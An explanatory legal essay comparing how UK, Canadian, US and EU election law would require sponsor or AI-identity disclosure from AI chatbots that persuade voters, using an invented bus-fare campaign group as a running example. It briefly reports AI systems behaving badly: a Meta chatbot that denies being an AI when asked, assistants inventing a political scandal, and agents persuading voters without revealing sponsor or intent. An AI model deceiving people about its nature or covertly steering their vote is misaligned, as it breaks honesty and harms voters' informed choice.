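# Disclosure rules for AI agents engaged in political persuasion

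## What an imprint is, and what changes when the canvasser is an AI

Election laws in many countries require campaign material to show who published it and on whose behalf. This statement is called an imprint in Britain, a disclaimer in the United States, and a tagline or authorization statement in Canada. Legislators wrote the rules for leaflets and posters and later extended them to online advertisements. Campaigns have begun to use AI systems that text or talk with voters one at a time, and it is unsettled how far the rules can apply to these conversations.

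The Labour Party's *Important information for postal voters*, a leaflet for the British elections of 7 May 2026, carries an ordinary imprint. It begins "Promoted by Hollie Ridley on behalf of the Labour Party", followed by their shared London address and the name and address of the printing firm. The Electoral Commission, the UK's elections regulator, defines the promoter in its *Draft statutory guidance on digital imprints* (2023) as whoever caused the material to be published. The party is the sponsor, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf the persuasion takes place. Digital imprints omit the printer but keep the names and addresses of the promoter and sponsor.

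The Electoral Reform Society, a British campaign group, points out in its *Briefing on Imprints* (2026) that an imprint can be fully lawful without revealing the publisher's financial backers, affiliations or partisan goals, and that it does not guarantee that the claims it accompanies are true.

The imprint duty began with print. A minister's answer in Hansard (2002), the record of Parliament, cites Acts of 1983 and 2000 that together required the names and addresses of the printer, publisher and promoter. Party political broadcasts need no imprint because other rules already govern them, according to the explanatory notes to the *Elections Act 2022*. *Making elections more transparent?* (Dommett, Luke and Gordon, 2025) traces the online duty to Scotland's 2014 independence referendum. The duty was extended to the whole UK on 1 November 2023, twenty years after the Electoral Commission began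 asking for it, according to the Commission's *New law shows voters who is behind political ads* (2023). Advertisements on podcasts and internet radio now need a spoken imprint, read slowly enough to follow.

### What the notice is for

When the British government decided to adopt digital imprints, it named two main benefits in the Cabinet Office's *Transparency in digital campaigning* (2021). Voters would see where campaign material came from, and the police and the Electoral Commission could more easily identify promoters and enforce the spending rules. Respondents to the consultation added that campaigners would become more accountable. The Electoral Reform Society also wants voters to be able to hold those who try to persuade them to account after the election.

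Knowing the source of a message helps voters judge how much to believe it. They may judge a warning about a hospital closure differently if it comes from a nurses' union than if it comes from the party hoping to win the seat. An imprint can also reveal that what looks like journalism is an advertisement. Both benefits depend on the imprint arriving with the message, which is easy when the message is a fixed text on paper. British law takes a similar approach online. The imprint must be in the post itself, or about one click away if the platform makes that impracticable, and it must stay attached when somebody shares the post unaltered.

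Voters, rivals and courts can hold a campaigner to account only if they can find the publisher. This is why an imprint must include a postal address, and why omitting the imprint is a criminal offence for which both the promoter and the sponsor may be liable. The rules also rest on the assumption that someone at the campaign read the material before it went out.

The regulator is interested in imprints because they help it track campaign spending. Holmes (2018), in *Improvements are needed to ensure transparency for voters in a digital age*, wrote as chair of the Electoral Commission that online imprints would give his staff a better idea of who ought to register and file a spending return. To start an investigation, they need a copy of the material, such as a leaflet that a resident kept, a screenshot, or an entry in a platform's library of political advertisements.

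### What an AI in the conversation changes

A persuasive AI agent is an AI system that converses with a voter, by text or voice, to change the voter's opinion or vote. Several companies sold such agents to American campaigns for the 2026 midterms. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at one of them, Vector Political, says the firm sent two and a half million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. He estimates that about 5 to 10% of recipients reply and that 10 to 20% of those go on for ten or more texts. That means about five to twenty of every thousand people texted end up in a long exchange. These are the vendor's own figures, though they are modest.

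Experimenters report the effect of such exchanges in two units that are easy to confuse. A scale point is one unit on a 0 to 100 attitude scale, on which a voter might rate a candidate before and after the chat. A percentage point, in this setting, is one voter in every hundred who changes sides. If a hundred voters all warm to a candidate from 40 to 44, the average rises by four scale points, but possibly no votes change. If four of them instead go from 0 to 100 and the other 96 don't move, the average still rises by four scale points, but four votes change. *Governing AI Persuasion*, Lin's policy brief for the Canadian institute Mila, reports that one in 11 Canadians who chatted with an agent promoting Mark Carney in 2025 switched their stated vote to him, which is about nine percentage points.

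A Republican strategist told NPR that a human nearly always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when the voter answers. The first message is therefore the same for everyone, much like a leaflet, and a notice would fit there easily. The difficulty for imprint law is that the persuading happens afterwards, in replies written for one person. Someone who screenshots the twelfth reply and passes it on will probably not capture the notice at the top.

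British guidance also decides item by item which material needs an imprint, and that is hard to do in a conversation. In an Electoral Commission example, a group that wants to restore the death penalty buys three advertisements. The one attacking a party that opposes the death penalty needs an imprint, and so does the one calling for a referendum. The one that only predicts good results from executions does not. An AI agent working for the same group could make all three arguments in a five-minute conversation, in whatever order the voter's questions prompted. A notice could cover the whole conversation, and Lin favours one that stays on screen throughout, but that would regulate the speaker instead of the text.

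Identifying the publisher is less of a problem than it first looks, at least when the campaign acts openly. Even if a candidate hires an agency that rents a texting platform running on another company's language model, the promoter is still whoever caused the messages to go out. But staff no longer read the messages before they are sent. The company Convos promises replies within 30 seconds in any language, and Lin argues that no campaign staff could vet that volume. Nathan Rifkin, who runs a texting firm for progressive campaigns, told NPR that people can goad chatbots into saying horrific things, which is worse when the bot is speaking as the candidate. Courts can still hold a chatbot's owner responsible, as a British Columbia tribunal did in 2024 when it found Air Canada liable for bad information from its website chatbot. But Lin notes that the passenger's loss could be measured in money,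 and nobody can do that for a vote cast on a false premise.

Of the functions an imprint serves, inspection suffers most when the canvasser is an AI. Thousands of people see a leaflet, so a journalist or a rival party will eventually get one, whereas only one person sees a chat. Lin observes that advert registries cannot readily capture replies written for individuals. Some record may still exist, since NPR found that the texting platforms gather data on what each voter wants and feed it back into the campaign's messaging. The campaign or its supplier may therefore hold the transcript, while the regulator and the opposing candidate have nothing and the voter has only their own conversation. If an agent promised lower taxes to a voter in one suburb and higher spending to a voter in the next, the two would have to compare their chats to find out. A regulator could not simply publish all the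 transcripts, because they would expose what voters had confided about their own politics.

Doorstep canvassers have always talked to one voter at a time, unscripted and unrecorded, and nobody has made them recite an imprint. That is a fair objection to requiring one from AI agents, and Lin thinks canvassers are a better comparison than advertisements. But a canvasser is visibly a person, usually says which party sent them, and can knock on only so many doors in an evening. Canvassing also takes volunteers, and a campaign that nobody believes in will struggle to find them. An AI agent removes all of these limits at once, and the voter may not know they are talking to one. One woman in Cleveland, describing her campaign texts to NPR, said "I really have no idea who's on the other side of that."

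### Machine, sponsor, instructions

Her complaint could mean several things. She might want to know whether she is texting a machine, or who is paying for it, or what it is trying to get her to do. These are separate facts, and a notice can reveal one while hiding the others. Take an invented opening text to a voter called Sam, in three versions:

- "Hi Sam, I'm an AI assistant texting people in Ward 4 about the council election. What matters most to you this year?"
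- "Hi Sam, I'm texting people in Ward 4 on behalf of Reyes for Council, 12 Mill Street. What matters most to you this year?"
- "Hi Sam, I'm texting people in Ward 4 and I've been told to persuade you to vote for Dana Reyes. What matters most to you this year?"

The version that mentions an AI assistant is an AI-identity disclosure. Sam learns only that the speaker is an AI, and could mistake the sender for the city's voter information service. The version that names Reyes for Council is a sponsor disclosure, which is what an imprint provides today. Sam learns who is behind the message but may assume a volunteer is sending it by phone. The version that admits the instruction to persuade is an intent disclosure. Sam learns that the message is meant to persuade and in which direction, but not who ordered it.

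Imprint law could manage without intent disclosure because the purpose of campaign material is usually obvious. On the Labour leaflet, the request for a Labour vote is in the largest type. The agents that Convos sets up are coached to say a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question, so the voter sees curiosity first and the argument later, if at all. Naming the sponsor tells the voter much of the agent's purpose when the sponsor is a candidate, because voters know what a candidate wants. It tells them very little when the sponsor has a name like the Ward 4 Neighbours' Forum, or when the agent's instructions are to make Sam feel that voting is pointless.

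Campaigns in North Dakota and California must already tell recipients in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant, NPR reports, which is a different duty from naming a sponsor. Lin would show voters both the AI notice and the sponsor's name, and have the sponsor keep the agent's written instructions for regulators to see on request. Regulators could then check the intent behind the messages, but voters would not be told it, although it is arguably what Sam would most like to know.

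### Who might be running the agent

Disclosure rules are easier to enforce when a party or candidate is using the AI. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the US House in West Virginia, told CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that he is "personally pretty against AI" but uses chatbots to text voters anyway. A campaign like his has a known name and address and an opponent who will complain, so the law could require any of the notices above with some hope of compliance, even though vendors told NPR that their clients are not keen on publicity.

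Britain requires outside groups to register once their spending passes a threshold, which the Cabinet Office's 2021 plan put at £10,000 across the UK. Groups below the threshold don't need an imprint on organic material, which is campaign content that nobody paid a platform to display. The UK government's *Imprints* (2026) calls this a loophole. The government's Representation of the People Bill, which has passed the Commons according to Unlock Democracy's *Democracy campaigners warn of missed opportunities*, would close it for groups but still exempt individuals. Both the threshold and the exemption assume that someone who spends little reaches few people. That assumption was reasonable for leaflets, but it is a poor one for software that lets one person hold thousands of conversations cheaply.

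Foreign and covert operators can run this kind of campaign too. Lin warns that publicly available models let any individual or organisation, anywhere, do so at low cost. In theory, British imprint rules apply wherever the promoter is, provided the material is available to the public in the UK. But an operator who is hiding will not write an honest notice, so a disclosure duty cannot inform voters in this case. It can still help investigators, who can act on the missing notice without having to prove that anything the agent said was false. Somebody has to spot the agent first, however, and only the voters it talks to are in a position to do so.

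A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT may have no campaign behind it. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that such assistants get voting facts wrong and recommend candidates. The think tank Demos tested five AI products on a single day before the 2026 Scottish election, and the errors included a wrong polling date and an expenses scandal that never happened, according to Local Government Lawyer. None of the notices helps much here, because the user already knew the app was an AI, nobody sponsored the answer, and nobody gave an order to persuade. Brazil's electoral court instead banned chatbot voting advice, which Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot voting advice could help and harm voters* considers too sweeping.

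Even this category is becoming less clear. The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters* describes American candidates tailoring what they publish so that AI models will recommend them. Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a group that recruits liberal-leaning candidates, says in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control, more control than they realize" over what chatbots tell voters about them. In these cases a campaign wrote the original words, and in Britain its web page might well carry an imprint, but the imprint is lost when the assistant paraphrases the page.

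## What existing sponsorship laws say about a chatbot

Whether a campaigner must name a sponsor depends on details such as who is speaking, who was paid and which channel carried the message. Fares First, an invented group of five people who want cheaper buses, is a useful case for comparing the rules. They think the Civic Party is the most likely to deliver them, though nobody in the party has asked for their help. Their website has a chatbot, built on a rented language model, that they have instructed to persuade visitors to vote Civic. They post links to it from the group's social media accounts. They also text 6,000 people who once signed a petition about fares. Each text opens with "Hi Sam, quick question: do you ever take the bus?", and the chatbot answers anyone who replies. The group pays about £3,000 in total, or the equivalent elsewhere, to the model company and the phone company,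 and pays no platform to show the material to anyone.

### United Kingdom

Under the Elections Act 2022, digital material that somebody paid a platform to publish as an advert needs an imprint if it is political, whoever the advertiser is. Material published without such a payment is organic, and needs an imprint only if the publisher is, or is acting for, someone on a fixed list. The list covers people who hold elected office, people standing or planning to stand for it, registered parties, and other campaigners who have registered for an election, a referendum or a recall petition.

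Electoral Commission guidance counts material as a paid advert only if someone paid the service hosting it to publish it. The costs of creating, setting up, operating or maintaining the material don't count, and a monthly bill from a model company is an operating cost. A paid influencer's post is organic for the same reason, because the money went to the influencer, not the platform. Fares First's chatbot and the posts are therefore organic. The group spends too little to have to register, so it isn't on the list and doesn't need an imprint. If the Civic Party had asked for the chatbot, the group would be publishing on behalf of a registered party and would need an imprint today.

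Paid and organic material also face different tests of purpose. A paid advert needs an imprint only if its "sole or primary purpose" can reasonably be regarded as winning or withholding support for a party, candidate, office-holder or referendum outcome. The Commission says a sponsored clip of a comedian mocking a minister would usually fail this test, because its main aim is to promote the comedian. The test for organic material is looser, because promoting somebody's electoral success only has to be one of its purposes. A chatbot that spends nine minutes on bus timetables and one on the Civic Party could meet the organic test.

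The paid test is easier to avoid. Suppose Fares First buys an advert reading "Ask our assistant about your bus fares". The Commission judges each piece of material by its own purpose, whatever the organisation's wider aims, and the advert on its own is about fares. It therefore arguably needs no imprint, even though all the persuasion happens on the organic page it leads to. The Commission could reasonably reply that the advert exists only to bring people to a partisan chatbot, but it would have to win that argument.

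The imprint rules don't cover text messages or telephone calls, so a voice agent that rings voters needs no imprint either. The minister told the committee examining the legislation that the government left out calls and texts because it considered an imprint impractical in either (debate republished by Parallel Parliament, 2021). This is a weak reason for excluding texts, since a single SMS holds 160 characters and the invented message to Sam, which named Reyes for Council and gave a street address, used 120.

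The exclusion is also narrow. It covers SMS, but the Commission lists MMS and messages on WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram as material that may need an imprint. A registered party that texts a voter by SMS needs no imprint, but it may need one if it sends the same message on WhatsApp or adds a photograph, which makes the text an MMS. American campaigns mostly run their AI agents by text, and a British party that did the same would be using the one written channel the Act does not cover. The guidance allows for secondary legislation to update the definitions for emerging technology, so ministers could change this without a new Act.

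What counts as the published material is less clear when a chatbot writes something new for each person. The Act defines publishing as making material available to the public or any section of it. The Commission says that a private messaging group between friends and an email that a party sends only to its members do not meet this definition. A chatbot's reply seems different because, although only one visitor sees it, that visitor is a stranger and anyone could have opened the same page. The Commission counts WhatsApp messages as published material, even though they also reach one phone at a time.

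There are three ways to read the definition, and each has different consequences for a campaign that does owe an imprint:

- The chatbot as a whole is the published material, because any member of the public can open it. One imprint beside the chat window would then be enough.
- Each reply is a separate publication. The campaign would need an imprint in or one click away from every message, and would have to work out the purpose of each one.
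- Replies to one person are not published at all. The page would need an imprint, but the sentences that do the persuading would be outside the Act.

It is probably best to treat the whole chatbot as one publication. This fits the Commission's inclusion of websites, and it is the only reading that lets a campaign cover the conversation without filling it with addresses. It works less well for a WhatsApp agent that contacts voters first, because there is no page to put the imprint on, so the opening message would have to include it.

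### What the Representation of the People Bill would change

The Bill would add a new kind of campaigner to the list of those who need an imprint on organic material. In the UK government's summary, this is any third-party campaigner that is not an individual and is not registered with the Electoral Commission as a recognised third party. Fares First fits this description, so if the Bill passes in this form, the group will need an imprint on its chatbot and posts if they count as election material, however little it spends. Its texts would still not need one, because the summary includes no change to the SMS exclusion.

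The Bill would keep the exemption for private individuals that the Electoral Reform Society describes, so any one of the five members could run the same chatbot in her own name without an imprint. The government wants the exemption because it does not want to burden people who are simply expressing political opinions online. That reason fits someone's posts better than it fits a chatbot, but the exemption would cover both because it depends on who the campaigner is.

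The Bill would also make the Electoral Commission the main enforcer of all imprint rules, a job it now shares with the police. The Commission could still refer cases to the police for prosecution. It could make small corrections to its guidance, such as updating a platform's name, without going through ministers and Parliament, but it would still need their approval for guidance on chatbots.

According to the UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) page, the government introduced the Bill in the Commons on 12 February 2026. MPs gave it a third reading on 2 September, and it reached the Lords the next day. As of 5 December 2026, it is in committee there, with sittings held on 2, 4, 24 and 30 November and more scheduled for 9, 14 and 16 December. It must then go through report stage and third reading, and the Commons must agree to any changes the Lords make. Fares First is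 therefore not yet subject to the duty, whose wording could still change.

Some campaigners wanted much more from the Bill. Who Targets Me, a group that tracks online political adverts, calls the Bill as first published a disappointment on digital campaigning in *The Representation of the People Bill, the Rycroft Review*. It welcomes the recommendations of the Rycroft Review, a government-backed inquiry into foreign influence in British elections. The Review proposed that adverts name whoever paid for them as well as whoever promoted them, and that the definition of paid political advertising include influencers. The influencer proposal matters for chatbots because it would end the rule that only money paid to the platform makes an advert. If a payment to an influencer counts, it is hard to see why a payment to a company that runs persuasive conversations should not. Emily Darlington, a Labour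 MP, also proposed a statutory repository of online political adverts, but it would not hold the Fares First chatbot, since nobody paid to place it.

### Canada

Canada's disclosure duty also depends on payment for placement. During the regulated pre-election and election periods, partisan and election advertising must carry a tagline identifying who authorised it. Elections Canada, the agency that runs federal elections, counts an online message as advertising only if it has a placement cost, or would normally have one. That definition covers messages in advertising space that a publisher usually sells but has given away. Messages on Fares First's own website still don't count, because people don't normally pay to post on their own sites.

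The chatbot therefore needs no tagline. Lin reaches the same conclusion about chatbots on a party's own site and those that reach people by email or text. Even a governing party could put a chatbot on its home page in the last week of an election, and the Act would not require the chatbot to tell visitors who authorised it. Visitors to a party's home page can work that out, but a chatbot on a Fares First page need not be connected to any named person. The large platforms' public registries cover only regulated adverts, so they would not list the chatbot either.

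A campaign may still have to report what it spends on a chatbot. In its handbook, Elections Canada tells a candidate's official agent, who is responsible for the campaign's money, to report the cost of designing, developing and distributing online communications used during the election, even if they aren't advertising. Lin concludes that for a chatbot on a campaign's own site, the development cost would count towards the spending limit, along with the share of running costs that falls within the election period. If a candidate paid $6,000 to build a chatbot and $12,000 a year to run it, about $7,200 would count in a 37-day election, which is the $6,000 plus roughly a tenth of the annual running cost. If the campaign had reused an existing system, the commercial value of an equivalent one would count instead of the development cost.

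Voters learn nothing from this while chatting. An expense return goes to the regulator and shows that a campaign paid for a chatbot, but not which conversations the chatbot had. The handbook passage also concerns candidates, while outside groups like Fares First file under their own rules, which cover partisan activities such as canvassing as well as adverts. Lin argues that a persuasive chatbot belongs in the same category as canvassing. If Elections Canada agreed, the cost of the Fares First chatbot would count as regulated spending, but the chatbot would still have no tagline.

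The group clearly incurs a placement cost if it boosts a post that links to the chatbot or pays a local news site to embed it. Texting is harder to classify. Fares First pays a phone company to carry messages to numbers it already holds, which is close to paying postage. If it paid a firm to supply the numbers as well and send the texts, it would be buying access to an audience. Elections Canada treats a paid influencer's post as advertising for that reason, while Britain takes the opposite position on influencers.

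Lin would go further and compare the fee that a model company charges per conversation to the cost of placing an advert. The comparison is strained because the fee pays for text but no audience. Fares First would owe it even if its five members were only testing the chatbot on each other. Britain's guidance expressly excludes such operating costs from the definition of a paid advert. Lin's other examples, such as a distributor that charges for each voter it brings to the chatbot, fit the existing test much better.

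The tagline rules leave a wider gap because they apply only in the regulated periods before and during an election. Fares First could pay to promote its chatbot for months beforehand without naming itself. Lin therefore proposes a year-round duty. Britain requires an imprint on paid political adverts at any time of year.

### United States

Federal rules cover only federal elections, so suppose that Fares First is American and wants Civic candidates to win seats in Congress. The statute is 52 U.S.C. § 30120, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC) fills in the detail in 11 CFR 110.11. If a group acting independently of any candidate needs a disclaimer, the disclaimer must name whoever paid for the message, give a street address, telephone number or web address, and state that no candidate authorised the message.

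Much depends on whether Fares First is a political committee. A group can become one by raising or spending more than $1,000 in a year to influence federal elections, but the courts have limited the term to groups that are controlled by a candidate or whose major purpose is electing candidates. Fares First exists to cut bus fares, so it probably isn't a political committee. A group of five people formed to elect Civic candidates probably would be, even if it spent the same money on the same chatbot.

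A political committee must put a disclaimer on any website it opens to the public, even if it pays no placement fee. Canada's rule is less strict and requires no tagline even on a party's own website. The notice on a committee's web page would presumably also cover a chatbot there, and the FEC requires disclaimers to be clear and conspicuous.

Other groups need a disclaimer only on a "public communication", and mainly when it expressly advocates the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate or asks for contributions. The FEC's definition, in 11 CFR 100.26, excludes the internet, except for communications placed for a fee on another person's website, device, application or advertising platform. Like Canada's placement cost, this fee condition means Fares First needs no disclaimer on its chatbot or its free posts.

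Even a paid placement might fall outside the rule, because the chatbot argues for a party, and "Vote Civic" does not identify a candidate. The chatbot would identify one if it said "Vote for the Civic nominee for Senate in Georgia." That can happen in a single exchange, if a voter asks who is running locally and the chatbot names the candidate and recommends her. To stay outside the rule, a group would have to instruct the chatbot never to answer that question, which voters are very likely to ask.

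### Are individually written messages "substantially similar"?

The texts to 6,000 people raise the question of whether an AI agent's messages are similar enough to one another to count as public communications, which matters for every American campaign using one. A telephone bank is a public communication, defined in 11 CFR 100.28 as more than 500 telephone calls "of an identical or substantially similar nature" within 30 days. The FEC uses nearly the same test for mass mailings on paper, and for email when a political committee sends more than 500 similar messages. Messages count as substantially similar if they share substantially the same template or language and differ only in non-material respects, such as the recipient's name, occupation or location.

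It is uncertain whether texts count as telephone calls for this purpose, since the definition does not mention them. The FEC also exempts small items, such as bumper stickers, on which a disclaimer would not conveniently fit. In a 2002 advisory opinion to Target Wireless, it extended that exemption to political adverts sent by SMS because of the length limit. Like the British minister's similar reasoning, this argument is weaker now that phones join long texts together and an agent may send a dozen in a row.

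If texts do count, the 6,000 opening messages are plainly similar, because they differ only in the recipient's name, and there are far more than 500 of them. But they only ask whether the recipient takes the bus and don't advocate anyone's election, so a group that is not a political committee doesn't have to put a disclaimer on them. The later replies may well tell Sam to vote for the Civic candidate, but each is written for one person, so they may not count as similar. Persuasive conversations naturally open with a neutral question and move on to tailored advocacy, so Fares First could avoid the disclaimer without planning to.

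The result changes if the FEC counts whole conversations. There is a good argument for doing so, since a telephone bank already consists of conversations. Volunteers work from a script, but voters interrupt and no two calls are the same, and nobody thinks this exempts a telephone bank from the rule. On this view, the chatbot's instructions are its script, and all conversations that follow them are substantially similar.

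The argument against rests on the wording, which requires a shared template or language within the communications themselves. A volunteer reads parts of the script aloud, but a chatbot's instructions never reach the voter. If those instructions amount to "persuade this person to vote for the Civic candidate, using whatever concerns them most", the chatbot may give a nurse an argument about night buses and a shop owner one about parking. Those differences are hard to call non-material because they change the substance of the message.

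The test would most likely catch a chatbot that uses a standard pitch and miss one that is given only a goal. This gives campaigns a reason to prefer the kind that adapts most to each voter. They could also have the model write a new opening message for each voter, which costs almost nothing. It would be strange to call ten thousand openings a template if they shared a goal but no sentences.

The threshold of 500 also helps small campaigns. The partner at Vector Political who spoke to NPR put reply rates at about 5 to 10%, so 6,000 texts would produce 300 to 600 conversations. If the FEC counted only conversations, Fares First could stay below the threshold by sending half its texts a month later. To prove that it had crossed the threshold, someone would need the transcripts and would have to judge how similar several hundred of them were.

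### European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) has the widest definition of the four. Political advertising means preparing, placing, promoting, publishing, delivering or disseminating a message "by any means", normally for remuneration, through in-house activities or as part of a political advertising campaign. The message must either come from or on behalf of a political actor, such as a party or candidate, or be liable and designed to influence an election or voting behaviour. An instruction to win votes for the Civic Party is good evidence that a chatbot's messages are designed to do so. The European Commission's *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025), a consultation draft, mentions AI among the techniques political advertising can use. It also counts as sponsors those who campaign for a party without the party's involvement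 or knowledge, as Fares First does.

So the chatbot is political advertising in EU law, but it needs no label, because Article 11 places the labelling duty on political advertising publishers. By definition, these publishers provide a political advertising service, and a service is an economic activity normally provided for payment. Fares First is advertising on its own account and sells nothing. Recital 24, part of the explanatory preamble, confirms that in-house activities are relevant only to Chapter III, which governs the use of personal data for targeting, while the labelling rules are in Chapter II. Recitals 47 and 48 also exclude users' unpaid posts, and messages and telephone calls where no advertising service is involved.

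The draft guidance divides the chapters in the same way. Chapter II applies whenever somebody provides a political advertising service, and Chapter III also covers campaigns that do their own targeting. The European Commission published the final version, *Guidelines to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025), on 8 October 2025. That was two days before the Regulation came fully into effect, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU guidelines on political-ads regulation* (2025). Such guidance cannot extend labels to in-house chatbots, because the limit comes from the Regulation itself. In the draft, the Commission describes the guidance as its own understanding of the rules, which does not bind the Court of Justice.

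The Regulation's definition includes chatbots, so Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr, who study digital campaigning, go too far when they state that the Regulation does not govern chatbots. For Fares First, they are right about the result that matters most to a voter, since no label appears. Two changes in the facts of that case would create duties.

If Fares First pays an agency to build the chatbot and run the conversations, the agency is preparing and delivering a political message for money, and whoever publishes the message must label it. The label must say that the message is a political advertisement, name the sponsor and anyone who ultimately controls it, and identify the election. It must also disclose any targeting and point to a transparency notice, which gives how much was spent and whether the money came from inside or outside the Union. Providers must keep their records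 for seven years. In the three months before an election, they may serve only EU citizens, foreign residents who can vote in that election, and bodies established in the Union and not controlled from outside it.

That is far more than a British imprint reveals, and it comes close to an intent disclosure, since the voter learns that the message is political advertising, though not which position it promotes. A voter talking to the agency's chatbot would get the fullest notice of any of the four systems, but would get none if the five members ran the same chatbot themselves.

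Which suppliers the Regulation covers will be disputed. It excludes purely ancillary services, including computer services, if they have no direct influence on the content or presentation of the advertisement. A company that rents out a language model supplies a computer service, but its model writes every sentence the voter reads. Regulators will probably treat a general-purpose model company as ancillary because it did not choose the message. A firm that sells chatbots tuned for campaigning will find it harder to claim the exemption. A group that splits the work between contracts to avoid the label also takes a risk, because recital 53 applies the duties to whoever in substance provides the service when a contractual arrangement is artificial.

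The other change concerns targeting, which Chapter III defines as techniques for addressing a political advertisement only to a specific person or group on the basis of their personal data. When Sam tells a chatbot about working nights and it builds its next argument on that, it has written a message for Sam alone. If this is targeting, Fares First would need Sam's explicit and separate consent to use the data for political advertising, and could not profile Sam by political opinions. It would also have to indicate that the message is a political advertisement and explain the logic of the targeting.

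The objection to the targeting reading is that Sam came to the chatbot, and answering a visitor is different from choosing an audience. Chapter III also applies only to online advertising, which may exclude the text messages. If the targeting reading prevailed, however, a voter talking to an in-house chatbot could have a right to refuse the tailoring without having a right under Chapter II to a label naming who is behind the chatbot.

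National governments may not be free to fill the gap. Article 4 bars member states from keeping or introducing transparency rules for political advertising that diverge from the Regulation, and recital 12 rules out both stricter and looser ones. A country that wanted sponsor labels on in-house chatbots would face the argument that they meet the Regulation's definition of political advertising, and that the EU has already decided which advertising must carry a label. It could answer that the Regulation harmonises only the rules for paid services. The EU's AI Act separately requires disclosure that the speaker is an AI, regardless of payment.

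Sponsor labels may also be pushing campaigns towards channels that don't require them. Who Targets Me reports that Meta and Google both left the EU's political advertising market in 2025, as Google had left Canada's in 2018. European parties can no longer buy adverts on the largest platforms, but they can still post for free and run their own chatbots, and neither needs a sponsor label.

### The four results for Fares First

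The last column gives the change of facts that would most easily create a duty to name the sponsor.

| Law | Chatbot on own site | Unpaid posts | Text messages | What would create a duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, now | No imprint | No imprint | Outside the rules | Registering as a campaigner, acting for a party, or paying a platform for a political advert |
| UK, if the Bill passes | Imprint | Imprint | Outside the rules | Already due, except on SMS and calls |
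| Canada | No tagline | No tagline | Probably no tagline | Paying for placement in a regulated period |
| US, federal | No disclaimer | No disclaimer | Unsettled, probably none | Becoming a political committee |
| EU | No sponsor label | No sponsor label | No sponsor label | Paying a firm to produce or deliver the conversations |

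## Laws that make an AI say it is an AI

None of the sponsorship laws requires Fares First to tell Sam that a machine is writing the messages. A few other laws do, or appear to. Of these, California's is the oldest American law to mention voting, and it requires less than press reports suggest.

### California's bot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) took effect on 1 July 2019. It prohibits using a bot online to communicate with a person in California, intending to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity. The ban applies only if the user aims to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to influence a vote or a sale. Users who clearly and conspicuously disclose that the bot is a bot are not liable.

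Suppose Fares First works in California, calls its chatbot Maya and gives it a photograph of a smiling woman. Maya may not count as a bot under the statute, which defines one as an online account that runs automatically, with people producing none or almost none of its posts and actions. Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019), a law firm's note, gives a spam Twitter account as an example. A chat window on the group's own website is not obviously an account. Text messages fit the definition even less well, because "online" means on a public-facing website or application, and a text thread is private. The law may therefore not cover the most common kind of agent in American campaigns.

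A social media account fits the definition better, but human involvement can exclude it. Suppose volunteers write and send the 6,000 opening messages through a social network, and the AI takes over when somebody answers. At the reply rates Vector Political reports for texts, 300 to 600 people answer. If the AI sends each of them five messages, it sends 1,500 to 3,000, between a fifth and a third of the account's total. Most of the account's posts therefore come from people, even though the AI wrote every sentence arguing for the Civic Party. A court might look at each conversation separately, but the definition refers to the account. ABTL's *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* (2019), an article for California trial lawyers, raises a similar doubt about customer-service accounts where an employee takes over after a few automated questions.

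The ban covers any public-facing website, so the size of Fares First's audience is irrelevant. The same article states that the law covers only bots on platforms with at least 10 million users, which the text does not support. That figure (10 million monthly American visitors) comes from the definition of "online platform", a term the law uses only to relieve the platforms' service providers of any duty. A large social network therefore has no duty under the law for the bots that other people run on it.

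### Why the two intents are hard to prove

Maya's name and photograph are good evidence that the group meant to mislead people about the bot's identity. A case would probably fail to show the other required intent, to deceive them about the content of the bot's messages. If Maya truthfully tells Sam that the Civic Party has promised to halve bus fares, Maya has misled Sam only about who is talking, which is lawful in California.

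If the promise is false, a prosecutor still has to show that the group knew it was. Language models sometimes invent things, so it is possible that nobody at Fares First wrote or read the sentence before Sam saw it. The statute requires that whoever uses the bot intend to deceive, and a careless user has no such intent. In 2018 a bot mostly repeated what its owner had typed, so a false statement from the bot usually came from the owner, but that is much less likely now.

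If Maya says "I've taken the 14 bus to work for twenty years", that single lie would meet both tests, because the false identity is also the false content. Fares First would be in legal trouble if it had put the bus story in Maya's instructions, but could say it didn't know if the model had made the story up. The instructions are therefore the best evidence in any case, but SB 1001 does not require anyone to keep them.

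The law also does not require a chatbot to announce that it is an AI. A group that runs a chatbot with no name and no notice, and never thinks about whether to disclose, has not intended to mislead anybody. NPR's report that Californian campaigns must identify a virtual assistant in their first message therefore goes further than the statute. Careful campaigns will disclose anyway, since one line of text is a complete defence.

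SB 1001 also doesn't specify who enforces it or what the penalty is. According to the ABTL article, courts are unlikely to let private individuals sue under it, and voters would struggle to show what they had lost. In *People v. Robots*, Stricke proposes suing under California's unfair competition law and fraud law, and expects such suits to be more likely to succeed over sales than over elections.

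### The amendment that failed

California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), introduced by Assembly member Lori Wilson, would have removed both intent tests. Anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it identified itself as a bot on first contact, answered truthfully when asked, and did not try to mislead people about being a bot. The bill covered an "account or application", which would have settled the doubt about chat windows. Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation. If each conversation counted as a violation, the 300 to 600 conversations in the example would have exposed Fares First to $300,000 to $600,000 in penalties.

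The duty to answer truthfully addresses chatbots that mislead users who ask whether they are talking to an AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) quotes tests by the magazine WIRED of Meta's celebrity chatbots, which carried a label stating that AI generated the messages. When asked whether it was an AI, a chef character replied, "I'm the real deal, baby!" Under SB 1001, Meta could argue that the label was sufficient disclosure regardless of what the bot said.

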